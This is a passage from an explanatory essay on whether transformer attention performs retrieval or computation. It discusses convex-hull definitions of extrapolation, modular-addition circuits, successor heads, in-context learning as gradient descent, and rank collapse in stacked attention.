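|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

With the trained network, the share of ImageNet test images inside the hull falls from 90% to 26% to 1%. Using only some of the features makes the test easier to pass, because an image that is a weighted average of training images on all 512 features is the same weighted average on any 30 of them. The share inside the hull on all 512 therefore can't be higher than the share on 30.

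The untrained network gives almost the same figures for ImageNet as the trained one, although only the trained one has learned features that distinguish a dog from a car. So training made the features useful in some way other than bringing new images inside the hull.

Two-dimensional maps of data can easily make extrapolation look like interpolation. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies in the convex hull of the other corners. But when Balestriero and colleagues plotted all the corners using eight popular methods for reducing data to two dimensions, many corners appeared to lie among the others.

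These experiments did not include text, but for raw text the result follows without them. Suppose we store each text as a long list of zeros and ones, with one slot for each possible token at each position. Every text is then a corner of a cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. A new text therefore lies outside the hull of any training set that doesn't contain it, even if it differs from a training text by only one comma. The same is true of vectors scaled to length 1, as the keys are in some transformers, because they all lie on a sphere.

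### How far outside the hull

Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reported similar findings for images before Balestriero and colleagues did. A short version of his work appeared in 2020. In the longer version, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), he found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the training images. This was also true of the 64 features in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

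He also measured distances in the pixel space of CIFAR-10. Two training images are 4,838 units apart on average, and the two most similar are 701 apart. The test image farthest from the hull is about 3,500 units outside it, roughly a quarter of the hull's full width. When he shuffled the pixels of all the images, the distances became orders of magnitude larger. Real test images are therefore outside the hull, but much closer to it than unrelated data would be.

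The gap still affects what an image shows. Yousefzadeh moved test images to the nearest point of the hull, which for one image was a blend of 26 training images. This mostly changed the object in the picture, not the background. A blend of training images therefore captures much of a new image but tends to miss the part needed to classify it.

He distinguishes two degrees of extrapolation. A classifier that has learned to recognise shoes extrapolates moderately when it classifies a new picture of a shoe, and extrapolates beyond its scope when it classifies a scan of a liver. He uses the word only in the moderate sense. Sceptics who say that networks can't extrapolate usually mean something closer to the second sense, so his results don't contradict them. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) nevertheless argue that theories of deep learning need to change, because those theories assume that models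 only interpolate.

### Lookup tables extrapolate too

The definition depends only on where the inputs lie. The discussion of kernel regression used three known points on the curve y = x², (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The hull of their inputs runs from 0 to 2, so estimating the value at x = 3 is extrapolation, whichever method is used.

| Method | Answer at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Lookup of the nearest entry | 4 |
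| Gaussian kernel regression, h = 0.5 | 3.99 |
| The parabola through the three points | 9 |
| Another curve through the three points, x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) | 15 |

The true value is 9. The nearest-neighbour table gives a wrong answer, but by the hull definition it extrapolates just as much as the parabola does, and so would a system that guessed at random. The definition depends only on the training inputs and the test input, so it can't distinguish lookup from computation.

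Methods that work from stored examples can also extrapolate well. Yousefzadeh describes earlier work on MNIST with Furong Huang. They reduced each image to 100 numbers and, for each digit, measured how far a test image was from the hull of the stored images of that digit. The closest hull gave the right label for more than 98.5% of the test images. This method is a clear example of a table with blending, since it compares each new image with weighted averages of stored ones.

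The argument refutes the claim that networks work by staying inside the convex hull of their training data, but few sceptics need that claim. Chollet's "local generalization" depends on being close to known examples, and a point can be close to them while lying outside their hull. His opponents gain little from the argument either, because under this definition almost every system extrapolates, including the ones they want to contrast with the model.

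If nearly all test inputs lie outside the hull, being outside it can't explain why a model gets some of them right and others wrong. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that this definition of extrapolation is a poor guide to generalisation, and they hope for "better suited geometrical definitions" that track generalisation more closely.

The argument does show that the training data alone don't determine an answer outside the hull. The last two curves in the table agree exactly on the three known points and differ by less than 0.4 anywhere between 0 and 2, but at 3 they differ by 6. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, proves that changing a polynomial outside the hull while keeping it almost the same inside requires a higher degree, and therefore more parameters than are needed to fit the data. Since many such curves fit the data equally well, the training procedure has to select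 a good one. He thinks this is why large networks need both spare parameters and the right kind of training.

On this account, a network's answers to new inputs depend partly on the form of its function and on how training chose among the functions that fit the data. A nearest-neighbour table can also answer inputs outside the hull. It repeats the closest entry, a rule that isn't learned. The two differ in how they produce their answers, but the hull test only checks whether an input lies inside the hull, so it can't distinguish them.

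### Interpolation in a smaller space

The most detailed reply to Balestriero and colleagues is Bonnasse-Gahot's *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), which defends the view that networks interpolate. Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the geometry but says that Balestriero and colleagues measured the convex hull in the wrong space.

He illustrates this with two neurons that respond to the same quantity. One responds most strongly at 0 and the other at 1, and each response falls off in a bell shape on either side of its peak. With suitable widths, the pair of responses is (1, 0.14) when the quantity is 0 and (0.14, 1) when it is 1. If these are the training examples, their hull is the straight line segment between the two pairs. At 0.5, both neurons respond at 0.61, but the midpoint of the segment is (0.57, 0.57), so the new case lies outside the hull.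 It is therefore extrapolation in the space of the neurons' responses, even though it is interpolation in the quantity itself.

To find such underlying quantities in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128 responses into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct the responses from them. When he fed the reconstructed responses back into the classifier, its accuracy stayed about the same with 8 numbers, and sometimes with only 4. With 8 numbers or fewer, almost all the test images lay in the hull of the training images.

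This is compatible with Yousefzadeh's finding that all test images lie outside the hull even in a network's last hidden layer, because Yousefzadeh used the 64 features unchanged, while the autoencoder can flatten a curved surface. Flattening can also make points look enclosed when they aren't, as the pictures of the cube's corners show. Bonnasse-Gahot partly answers this worry, since his compressed version keeps the information the classifier needs.

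But a classifier's last hidden layer needs very little information, because all that remains is to choose one of ten labels. He also found that the better a classifier was, the fewer numbers it took to describe this layer, as one would expect if good classifiers discard everything except the label. Interpolation at this stage may therefore be real, but it happens after the network has already grouped the images by label.

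Bonnasse-Gahot then asked whether being inside the hull matters. With 16 numbers per image, about half the test images were inside, so he could compare the two groups. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict whether an image was classified correctly. Distance from the nearest training image was a much better predictor, and closer images were more likely to be classified correctly. This pattern was stronger in better classifiers. He takes it as typical of interpolation and as support for Chollet.

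The same pattern would also appear if unusual images are simply harder to classify. A badly written 4 is far from most other 4s, and people misread it too. So the link between distance and error fits both a system that compares new images with stored ones and one that applies a general method to unclear evidence. The experiments used small image classifiers, and a language model working through a problem might not show the same pattern.

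### Regions with enough training data

The same problem arose in physics, where researchers had often assumed that models predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them are accurate because they interpolate. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) studied such models. One of its tests used 192,000 atomic arrangements from liquid water for training and 2,847 from 54 forms of ice for testing.

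When Zeni and colleagues described each arrangement with two numbers, all the test cases lay in the hull. With 10 to 20 numbers, almost none did. This was true even for a cluster of 13 gold atoms that only vibrated in place, so nothing really new happened to it. In some crystals, a noticeable share of test cases lay inside the hull, but these were exact copies of training cases.

They then measured how densely the training data cover the area around a new case, by comparing the number of nearest training cases with the volume they take up. The lower the density, the larger the errors in the predicted forces tended to be. The strength of this relationship depended on the material, the model and the way of describing the atoms. Even so, density was a useful indicator of accuracy, unlike whether the case was in the hull.

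Engineers who use the hull as a safety limit have also looked for alternatives. In constraint learning, a trained model becomes part of a larger optimisation problem, and the optimiser must avoid inputs for which the model is unreliable. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites Balestriero and colleagues to suggest that staying inside the hull may be too cautious, and discusses an enlarged hull. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review, also warns that in high dimensions the hull test puts most points outside the training distribution.

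Millière and Buckner use a definition based on support from the training data. It resembles the density measure but covers whole tasks as well as inputs. The definition doesn't specify how to measure similarity, which is harder to decide for a conversation than for a group of atoms.

### What each definition implies

The definitions conflict even in simple cases. Suppose the data lie on a semicircular arch of radius 1, with positions running from 0° at the right end to 180° at the left. The training points are at every degree from 20° to 70° and from 110° to 160°, with a gap at the top.

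| New point | In the hull? | Between known points along the arch? | Well supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the arch at 40.5° | no | yes | yes |
| On the arch at 90°, in the gap | no | yes | no |
| On the arch at 175°, near the end | no | no | no |
| Halfway between the centre and the top | yes | not on the arch | no |

By the hull definition, only the last point is interpolation, although it is unlike anything in the data. The point at 40.5°, which has a training point half a degree away on each side, is extrapolation.

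The hull definition also counts two different kinds of generalisation as extrapolation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, describes extrapolation as asking what lies beyond the known examples, and adds a third category for generalising into a new dimension, such as guessing a function of two variables from a function of one. Ordinary inputs can also lie in a new dimension by accident. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if inputs contain more numbers than there are training examples, the examples all lie in a flat space of lower dimension, and a new input almost never lies in it.

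If interpolation means that a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data, then modern networks do not merely interpolate. But neither do most lookup tables, so this definition doesn't settle whether attention is retrieval or computation.

If interpolation means that a new case lies between known cases along a curved surface, a network's last layers may well only interpolate. But the network first has to find the new case's position on the surface, which may take a lot of computation. Suppose a model represents every addition problem by a single number, the total. The problem 49 + 51 then lies between two problems from its training, 49 + 50 and 50 + 52, and interpolating between them gives the right answer. However, the model has to add 49 and 51 to place the problem on this scale.

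This definition can also make the sceptic's claim impossible to refute. After almost any success, someone can look for coordinates that put the new case between old ones. The claim has content only if the sceptic names the coordinates beforehand or shows that the model uses them.

Defining interpolation by support from the training data makes the sceptic's claim testable, but the definition still describes which inputs a system can handle, not how it handles them. Block's machine never receives an unsupported input, because its list covers every conversation, while a pocket calculator uses the same method for 2 + 2 as for a sum nobody has typed. We can't distinguish these two machines by their success on well-supported inputs. A lookup table is much less likely to succeed where support is thin, because even its nearest entries then have little to do with the question. To use such success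 as evidence, researchers have to choose their measure of similarity before they see which answers are right.

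## The view that blending is a step of computation

An attention head's average can be useful because it differs from every value that went into it. A candidate's share of the vote, for example, can't be read from any single ballot. On the computational view, many of the averages that heads compute are useful in this way. Some are results, such as a proportion, and others are operands, quantities that a later operation uses.

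A thought experiment in which a head's temperature is lowered until it returns a single value separates blending as computation from imperfect retrieval. The sharper head does the job better if the average was a blurred record, but it discards information that the next layer needs if the average was a result or an operand.

### Counting with equal weights

Suppose a model has to determine whether most tokens in a seven-token text are nouns, and four of them are. Earlier layers have given each noun the value 1 and every other token the value 0. If all the keys match the query equally well, each value gets a weight of 1/7 and the head returns 4/7. A feed-forward neuron that activates only when this output is above 1/2 can then signal a majority.

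The head's output, 4/7, is the fraction of the seven tokens whose value is 1. It neither equals nor approximates any single token's value. A sharper head would return one token's 0 or 1, which isn't enough to determine that fraction.

The question is about the whole text, so the result should be the same for every query. An equal average over everything is therefore not the failed search that a proponent of the retrieval view might take it for. The example doesn't show that trained models count in this way, but researchers have found a trained network that uses an average as an operand.

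### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do at twelve, so eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 in place of 12. Some networks found the answer from the midpoint of two vectors.

On a 12-hour dial, for example, 1 sits at 30° and 3 at 90°. A head that gives both numbers equal weight returns the midpoint of the straight line between them, which lies inside the dial in the direction of 60°. The feed-forward network then doubles the angle to 120°, the position of 4.

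The midpoint's direction is half the sum of the two angles, so doubling it gives the sum. The restart at twelve needs no extra step, because directions repeat after 360°.

| Hours | Midpoint's direction | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Doubled angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 60° | 0.87 | 120° | 4 |
| 6 and 10 | 240° | 0.50 | 480°, the same as 120° | 4 |
| 6 and 8 | 210° | 0.87 | 420°, the same as 60° | 2 |
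| 1 and 7 | none | 0 | none | none (should be 8) |

The midpoint of 6 and 10 is on the opposite side of the dial from the midpoint of 1 and 3, but on the same line through the centre. All pairs that add up to 4 on the dial have their midpoints on this line. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the same position for both sides, because it turns a difference of 180° into a full circle. Zhong and colleagues call the method Pizza, since the network in effect finds which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

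The method fails for opposite hours. The vectors for 1 and 7 cancel, so their midpoint is at the centre, and the same is true of 2 and 8. The two pairs have different sums, but later parts of the network cannot distinguish them using only the midpoint. When two hours are nearly opposite, their midpoint is a very short vector, which small errors can easily outweigh.

With 59 numbers on a dial, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The networks handle these pairs by using several dials at once, each with the numbers in a different order, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one dial can be close together on another.

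The midpoint is an operand because the network still has to double its angle to get the answer. It also passes the temperature test, because a head sharp enough to return only the vector for 1 would leave all twelve answers possible.

### How researchers identified the method

The network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely has constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, as softmax does when all the scores are equal. They trained it on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, and it also answered all the remaining pairs correctly. But this accuracy doesn't show which method the network uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described a similar network that used a different method, now called Clock, which multiplies the coordinates of the two vectors to add their angles directly.

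If a network uses the Pizza method, the score it gives the right answer should fall as the two numbers get further apart on the dial, because their midpoint gets closer to the centre, whereas with Clock the distance should make no difference. In the constant-attention network, the scores did depend on the distance.

Zhong and colleagues then removed everything except one dial from the network's number vectors. Accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and the network failed on every pair of numbers separated by certain distances, as Pizza predicts. Accuracy was 91.4% with three dials and 100% with all six that the researchers identified. For each of the three main dials, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

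They found that networks with ordinary attention mostly used Clock, in which attention helps multiply the inputs, although one wide network fitted their definition of Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this finding in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons in hundreds of networks and in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. With both kinds of attention, these inputs formed the disc produced by adding pairs of points on a circle. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

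*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two methods as one. In its account, each dial narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the network picks the candidate on which the dials agree.

Ordinary attention also adds by blending if these critics are right, and it multiplies if Zhong and colleagues are right. Either way, the head's output is not a blurred copy of one of the numbers.

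These were small networks that learned a single task. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and they left the other arrangements for later study. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use blending for something other than retrieval, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

### Heads that change what they read

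A head can also produce something new from a single token. Its contribution when it attends to a token depends on its value matrix and its output matrix, the head's own block of the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. Some heads contribute roughly a copy of the token, but the design doesn't require this.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that take a token such as "Monday" and favour the next one in its sequence, "Tuesday". They collected eight kinds of ordered token, including days, months, letters and numbers up to 200. For each token, they calculated which member of its sequence a head would favour if it attended to that token alone. They counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the next member for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

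To test whether one head in Pythia-1.4B simply stores a separate pair for each token, Gould and colleagues looked for common components in the vectors it reads. They found ten, one for each final digit of a token's position in its sequence. The component for 2 appears in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February", "second" and "twelve". A simple classifier they trained to recognise the final digits of numerals also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences.

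The head uses these components. When Gould and colleagues subtracted the component for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked for 89% of the numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% of the months. They did not work for days or letters. The head therefore seems to apply a shared rule to some sequences, but for others it may be closer to a list of stored pairs.

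In ordinary text, the same head also helps complete acronyms. Its most common use was moving along a sequence, which accounted for 38% of its improvement to the model's predictions.

Successor heads weaken the idea that a head just returns what it finds in the text, because they produce "Tuesday" when the text contains only "Monday". A defender of the retrieval view can still describe "Tuesday" as the value stored under the key "Monday", but only if that table is in the model's weights. Successor heads provide no evidence about blending, though, because the step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" comes from the matrices and would be the same if the head used hard lookup. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, so transforming several values and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging them first.

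### Learning from examples in the prompt

On the kernel view, in-context learning is a vote among the examples in the prompt. The model may instead fit a rule to the examples and then apply it.

Suppose the prompt gives two examples, in which the input 1 has the output 2 and the input 2 has the output 4, and then asks for the output for 3. A simple learner could use the formula y = wx, start with w = 0 and improve w by gradient descent on the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

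w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1,

so the learner predicts 3 for the new input. The same prediction can be written as

0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.

This is a weighted sum of the example outputs. Each weight is the step size times the product of the example's input and the new input. A head can therefore take a step of gradient descent without storing w, if its keys are the example inputs, its values are the example outputs and its query is the new input. A second layer can do the same with the errors left after the first step, 1 and 2. This raises the prediction to 4.5, and further layers bring it closer to the correct answer, 6.

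Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) worked out this kind of construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They then trained attention layers on regression problems. In the simplest case, a single layer without softmax, the trained weights matched the construction.

Other researchers compared trained transformers with standard statistical methods. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that each gave examples of a new linear function. The transformers predicted about as well as least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. Averaging the nearest examples did much worse. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues reported that shallower transformers behaved more like gradient descent and deeper ones more like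 least squares.

This is good evidence that transformers can learn to fit a rule, but weaker evidence about softmax averaging. Softmax weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, whereas the weights in the example add up to 0.9 and would be negative if the input were negative. The exact match with gradient descent was for attention without softmax. Garg and colleagues used a standard transformer, but its feed-forward layers could have done much of the computation. The denoising layer that Smart and colleagues trained is more relevant to softmax averaging, because it uses softmax and its average equals a gradient step on a Hopfield energy. But that step updates an estimate of a vector and does not fit a rule to input-output pairs.

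Similar predictions also don't prove that two systems take the same steps. Gradient descent approaches the least-squares answer if it runs long enough, so a network's final predictions may not reveal which method it used.

It is less clear that large language models learn from prompts in this way. The experimental transformers trained only on regression problems, while language models train mostly on ordinary text. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model examples in a prompt, and separately trained it on examples by gradient descent. The order of the examples affected the two procedures differently, and the procedures changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. This is evidence against a simple equivalence between learning from a prompt and gradient descent on the model's own weights, but the model could still run some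 other learning procedure inside its layers.

### Programs built from lookups

Computers spend much of their time looking things up. To add two numbers, a program reads them from memory, adds them and stores the result, which a later instruction may read. A transformer can work similarly if it writes each step of the program as tokens and its heads read back the steps they need.

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer built at Percepta that runs programs. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C programs can be compiled to. Given a program that adds 3 and 5, the transformer writes 3, 5 and 8, with some bookkeeping for each step, then outputs the 8 and halts. It has seven layers with 18 heads each, and its queries and keys are only two-dimensional.

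Two numbers are enough for exact lookup. Suppose the item at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a head that needs address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is then

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j equals i. If the head needs address 3, for example, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5.

Percepta's transformer uses hard lookup. In this example, softmax would give address 3 only 56% of the weight. But multiplying all the scores by 20 would leave less than a hundred-millionth of the weight for all the other addresses combined, however many there were. Softmax attention can perform the same lookups almost exactly, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish the scores.

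The transformer also uses plain averages to compute running totals. If every key is the same, a head returns the mean of all the values so far, and multiplying this by the number of tokens gives their sum. The transformer uses such sums to track its place in the program and how many numbers are on the stack, a temporary list that the program works on. To add 3 and 5, the program puts both on the stack and then replaces them with their sum, which changes the count by +1, +1 and −1. The mean of these changes is 1/3, and multiplying by three gives the correct count, 1.

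Given a Sudoku-solving program, the transformer solved every puzzle in its benchmarks, including some very hard ones. It can run for millions of steps, and its answer is correct if the program is correct.

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues had already shown in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* that a transformer with hand-set weights, run in a loop, can emulate a simple computer with function calls and conditional branches. The programs it can run include in-context learning algorithms. *Thinking Like Transformers* starts instead with a programming language in which each program should ideally translate into a particular transformer.

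The results show what a transformer can do with suitable weights. Researchers set the weights by hand in one case and generated them with a compiler in the other, so neither result shows that training on text produces such programs.

### Retrieval within computation

When a processor reads a number from memory, it retrieves a stored item unchanged, and that read is also a step in a computation. A step can therefore be retrieval and still be part of a computation. A blog post from Poggio Lab applies this comparison to transformers, treating attention as the memory read and the feed-forward network as the processor.

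The distinction still makes sense for a single step. By the plain definitions, a sharp lookup is retrieval, while returning 4/7 or a midpoint is computation. But the answer for one step doesn't carry over to the whole model. A machine that used only exact lookups for its memory could run any program, given enough memory and a simple processor, so showing that most attention heads perform sharp lookups would not show that the model is a lookup table.

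Block's machine also performs a series of lookups, but each one returns a finished sentence. In a program, the result of one step can become the input to another, so the final output can be one that no table lists.

Being able to run any program doesn't make a machine intelligent, because it could run Block's program. Whether a trained model is intelligent depends on which programs it contains.

### From a memorised table to a circuit

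In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz use studies of models' inner workings to argue against the view that language models rely only on superficial statistics. They mention Block's machine only in a footnote, as a related view, but some of their evidence applies to it directly.

Their main example is Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 on reaching 113. At first the network memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%.

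To follow the change, the researchers repeatedly switched off parts of the network during training. They measured how well the memorised answers worked alone by switching off the parts that formed a general method for addition, and how well the general method worked alone by switching off everything else. The general method developed while the network was still using the memorised answers. Training also penalised large weights, and keeping both increased the penalty, so the network gradually lost the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new examples became almost perfect during this last stage.

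Beckmann and Queloz describe this as a move from rote memorisation to grasping a principle. The word "grasping" is debatable, but the network had clearly stopped working as a table of sums. It improved while losing its stored answers, whereas Block's machine would only get worse if someone erased its tapes. The argument doesn't depend on the dispute over Clock and Pizza, because both are general methods.

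Their other example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained 64 simple classifiers, one for each square, to read the state of the board from the model's internal vectors, and the classifiers were almost always right. When the researchers edited the vectors to change a square, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. Block's machine would have no internal representation of the board to edit, because it would compare the list of moves directly with the lists on its tapes.

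Both examples come from small models that learned one narrow task. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that large models rarely rely on a single neat method and usually run many simple procedures in parallel. Even Othello-GPT seems to build its representation of the board partly from rules that each apply to one square in one situation.

### Whether each step is still a small table

A sceptic might accept all this and still say that each step is a lookup in a small table, so a chain of steps is just a series of lookups. The successor head could store pairs of days, and the feed-forward network could store answers to small problems.

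By that standard every digital computer is also a lookup table, because engineers can build a whole processor from NAND gates alone, and each gate's behaviour fits in a table with four entries.

Adding on paper shows that chained lookups in a small table can produce answers that no entry in the table contains. To add two 20-digit numbers column by column, a person needs a table of 200 entries, which gives the sum of every two digits with and without a carried 1. Twenty lookups are enough to solve any of 10⁴⁰ problems, whereas a table of the answers themselves would need 10⁴⁰ entries. The answer depends on how the person passes the carries from one column to the next.

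Block's argument depends on a large table that already contains every reply. A chain of small tables can produce answers that nobody stored, though that doesn't prove the chain has the richness he was looking for.

Some steps also do more than look up values in a small table. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the feed-forward network in Pizza doubles the angle by approximating the area under a curve. Each neuron adds the area of one thin rectangle, and the total gives the score for each possible answer.

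This account let them prove a limit on the approximation's error from the network's weights, without running the network on every pair of numbers. Their standard was modest, requiring only that the error be smaller than the quantity itself. But a table of unrelated entries would have to be checked in full, because checking some entries reveals nothing about the rest.

In language models, the evidence is mixed. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a study of Llama-3.1-8B that found 28 neurons, in one feed-forward layer, that the model uses for several kinds of addition. When asked which month is eight months after June, the model turns the question into 8 + 6, gets 14, and later converts this to February. It uses the same neurons for days of the week and for ordinary sums. If the model looked up answers in a separate table for each kind of question,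 it would not need a shared adder. But the addition happens in the feed-forward layer, so it isn't an example of attention computing by blending.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, relies partly on stored sums to add numbers. For 36 + 59, it uses them to estimate a total of about 92, and in parallel it works out from the last digits that the answer ends in 5. It then combines the two results to get 95, so the stored sums supply only one of the inputs to that final step.

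The same model can use both a chain of lookups and a direct lookup. When it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its representation of Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps produce "Austin". The model also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The correct answer alone would not show how much each route contributed.

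## What a weighted average cannot output, and what the rest of the network adds

An attention head can return results that none of its values contains, such as a proportion or a midpoint, but its output always lies in the convex hull of those values. This is because the hull contains every weighted average of them with non-negative weights that sum to one, and softmax weights always meet both conditions.

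The proof assumes nothing about how the model computes its queries, keys and values, so the limit holds whatever matrices the model has learned, as Sargolzaei (2026) points out in *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves a partial converse, that a head can reach the whole hull if its query can produce every possible pattern of scores. Strictly, the head can only approach the edges, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. A head with 128 numbers per key can't produce every pattern of scores over a thousand tokens, so it may reach only part of the hull.

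*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) notes that averaging can narrow the spread of the values but never widen it, and that a head can't easily output zero, because its weights have to add up to one. The paper's claim that an output of zero requires values of zero is too strong, since 1 and −1 also average to zero. But a head whose values all lie between 1 and 3 can't output zero, even if none of them is relevant.

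An average of good answers can also be a bad answer. Suppose a car must avoid a tree, and the values are −1 for steering left and 1 for steering right. Their average, 0, steers the car into the tree. *Settling* (2026) argues that a single average used as the final answer provides no way to reject such a compromise. The paper also warns against extending this point to whole transformers, which can transform the average further or choose one option at the end, as language models do whenever they pick a token.

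### A query outside the keys

Suppose three items have keys 1, 2 and 3, each item's value equals its key, and the query is 4. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives the items weights of about 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81, so the output is 2.79. A straight line through the three points gives 4. Moving the query further away brings the kernel's output closer to 3 but never past it. The output is 2.92 for a query of 5 and 2.999 for a query of 10.

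The line's answer is not always the better one. If the true function stops rising at 3, the average is much closer.

The example's query, 4, lies outside the hull of the keys, which runs from 1 to 3, but the output, 2.79, lies inside the hull of the values. Attention is therefore extrapolating in its input while interpolating in its output.

When vectors have many dimensions, a query usually lies outside the keys' hull. If a thousand keys and a query are spread evenly through a ball in 128 dimensions, the chance that the keys enclose the query is at most 1,000/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. An even chance would require roughly 10¹²⁶ keys. The Bárány–Füredi theorem, as Balestriero and colleagues state it, would put that threshold at about 10¹⁷, which is far too low. Trained keys aren't spread evenly through a ball, but in models that scale queries and keys to length 1, every query lies outside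 the keys' hull unless it equals one of the keys.

The survey *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) concludes from the hull proof that attention interpolates in the space of values. This conclusion doesn't show whether the output is right.

### How a transformer leaves the hull

The layer multiplies each head's average by an output matrix and adds the results. These matrices can contain negative numbers, so the layer can subtract one head's result from another's. In the example, a head with a very low temperature returns about 3, and a head with equal weights returns 2. If the output matrices double the first result and reverse the sign of the second, the sum is about 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.

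For a query of 5, the two heads still return 3 and 2, so the layer still gives 4, which shows that it isn't fitting a line. With these matrices, the first head contributes between 2 and 6 and the second between −3 and −1, so their sum always stays between −1 and 5. The layer can therefore produce outputs outside the hull of the original values, but only within this larger range.

Multiplying one head's output by a matrix is a linear operation, so the result stays in the convex hull of the transformed values. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues that non-negative weights are only a weak constraint on an ordinary transformer, because the value and output matrices can do the subtracting.

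A skip connection then adds the heads' combined result to the token's running vector. The sum can lie outside the hull, and the addition preserves information that attention discards. A head uses its query only to take dot products with the keys, so any part of the query at right angles to all the keys has no effect. With keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, the queries (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) produce the same output. The running vectors from which the model computed these queries still distinguish the two cases.

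Sargolzaei proved this loss for the Hopfield update and also tested trained attention by repeating its update until it settled. Retrieval accuracy fell to near chance, while a single step kept useful information about the query. On the retrieval view, a memory completes its recall by settling, so this result suggests that trained attention does something else with the query.

The feed-forward network isn't restricted to averages. In the networks that add on a clock face, for example, it turns the midpoint of 1 and 3 into the position of 4, although no average of the vectors for 1 and 3 points towards 4.

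Depth also changes what a head can return, because each layer's values are computed from the previous layer's output. But depth adds very little when attention is used without the rest of the network.

### What happens when attention is stacked by itself

Suppose three tokens hold the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and each layer uses the current numbers as queries, keys and values. The gap between the largest and smallest starts at 2 and shrinks to 0.37 after one layer, 0.006 after two and about 0.00000005 after three. Each layer averages numbers that the previous layer has already drawn together. The gap also shrinks faster with each layer, because tokens with similar vectors have similar queries and therefore similar weights.

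Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a general version of this. Let r measure how far the tokens' vectors are from all being identical. A single-head layer reduces r to at most

(4β/√d) r³,

where d is the length of the queries and keys, and β is a limit on the size of the learned matrices. If the factor in brackets is 1 and r starts at 0.1, the bound is 10⁻³ after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. Using several heads doesn't prevent it, although it makes the bound looser. The theorem guarantees collapse only when the matrices and the initial differences are small enough, but the researchers saw it much more widely in experiments.

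Skip connections can stop the collapse. Dong and colleagues proved that, for some choices of matrices, a network with skip connections keeps the tokens at least as far apart as they started, however many layers it has. When they removed the skip connections from the models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the tokens' vectors quickly converged. Their theory implies that feed-forward networks slow the collapse, but these networks didn't seem to help in that test. The researchers caution that removing the skip connections also gave the feed-forward networks inputs unlike those from training.

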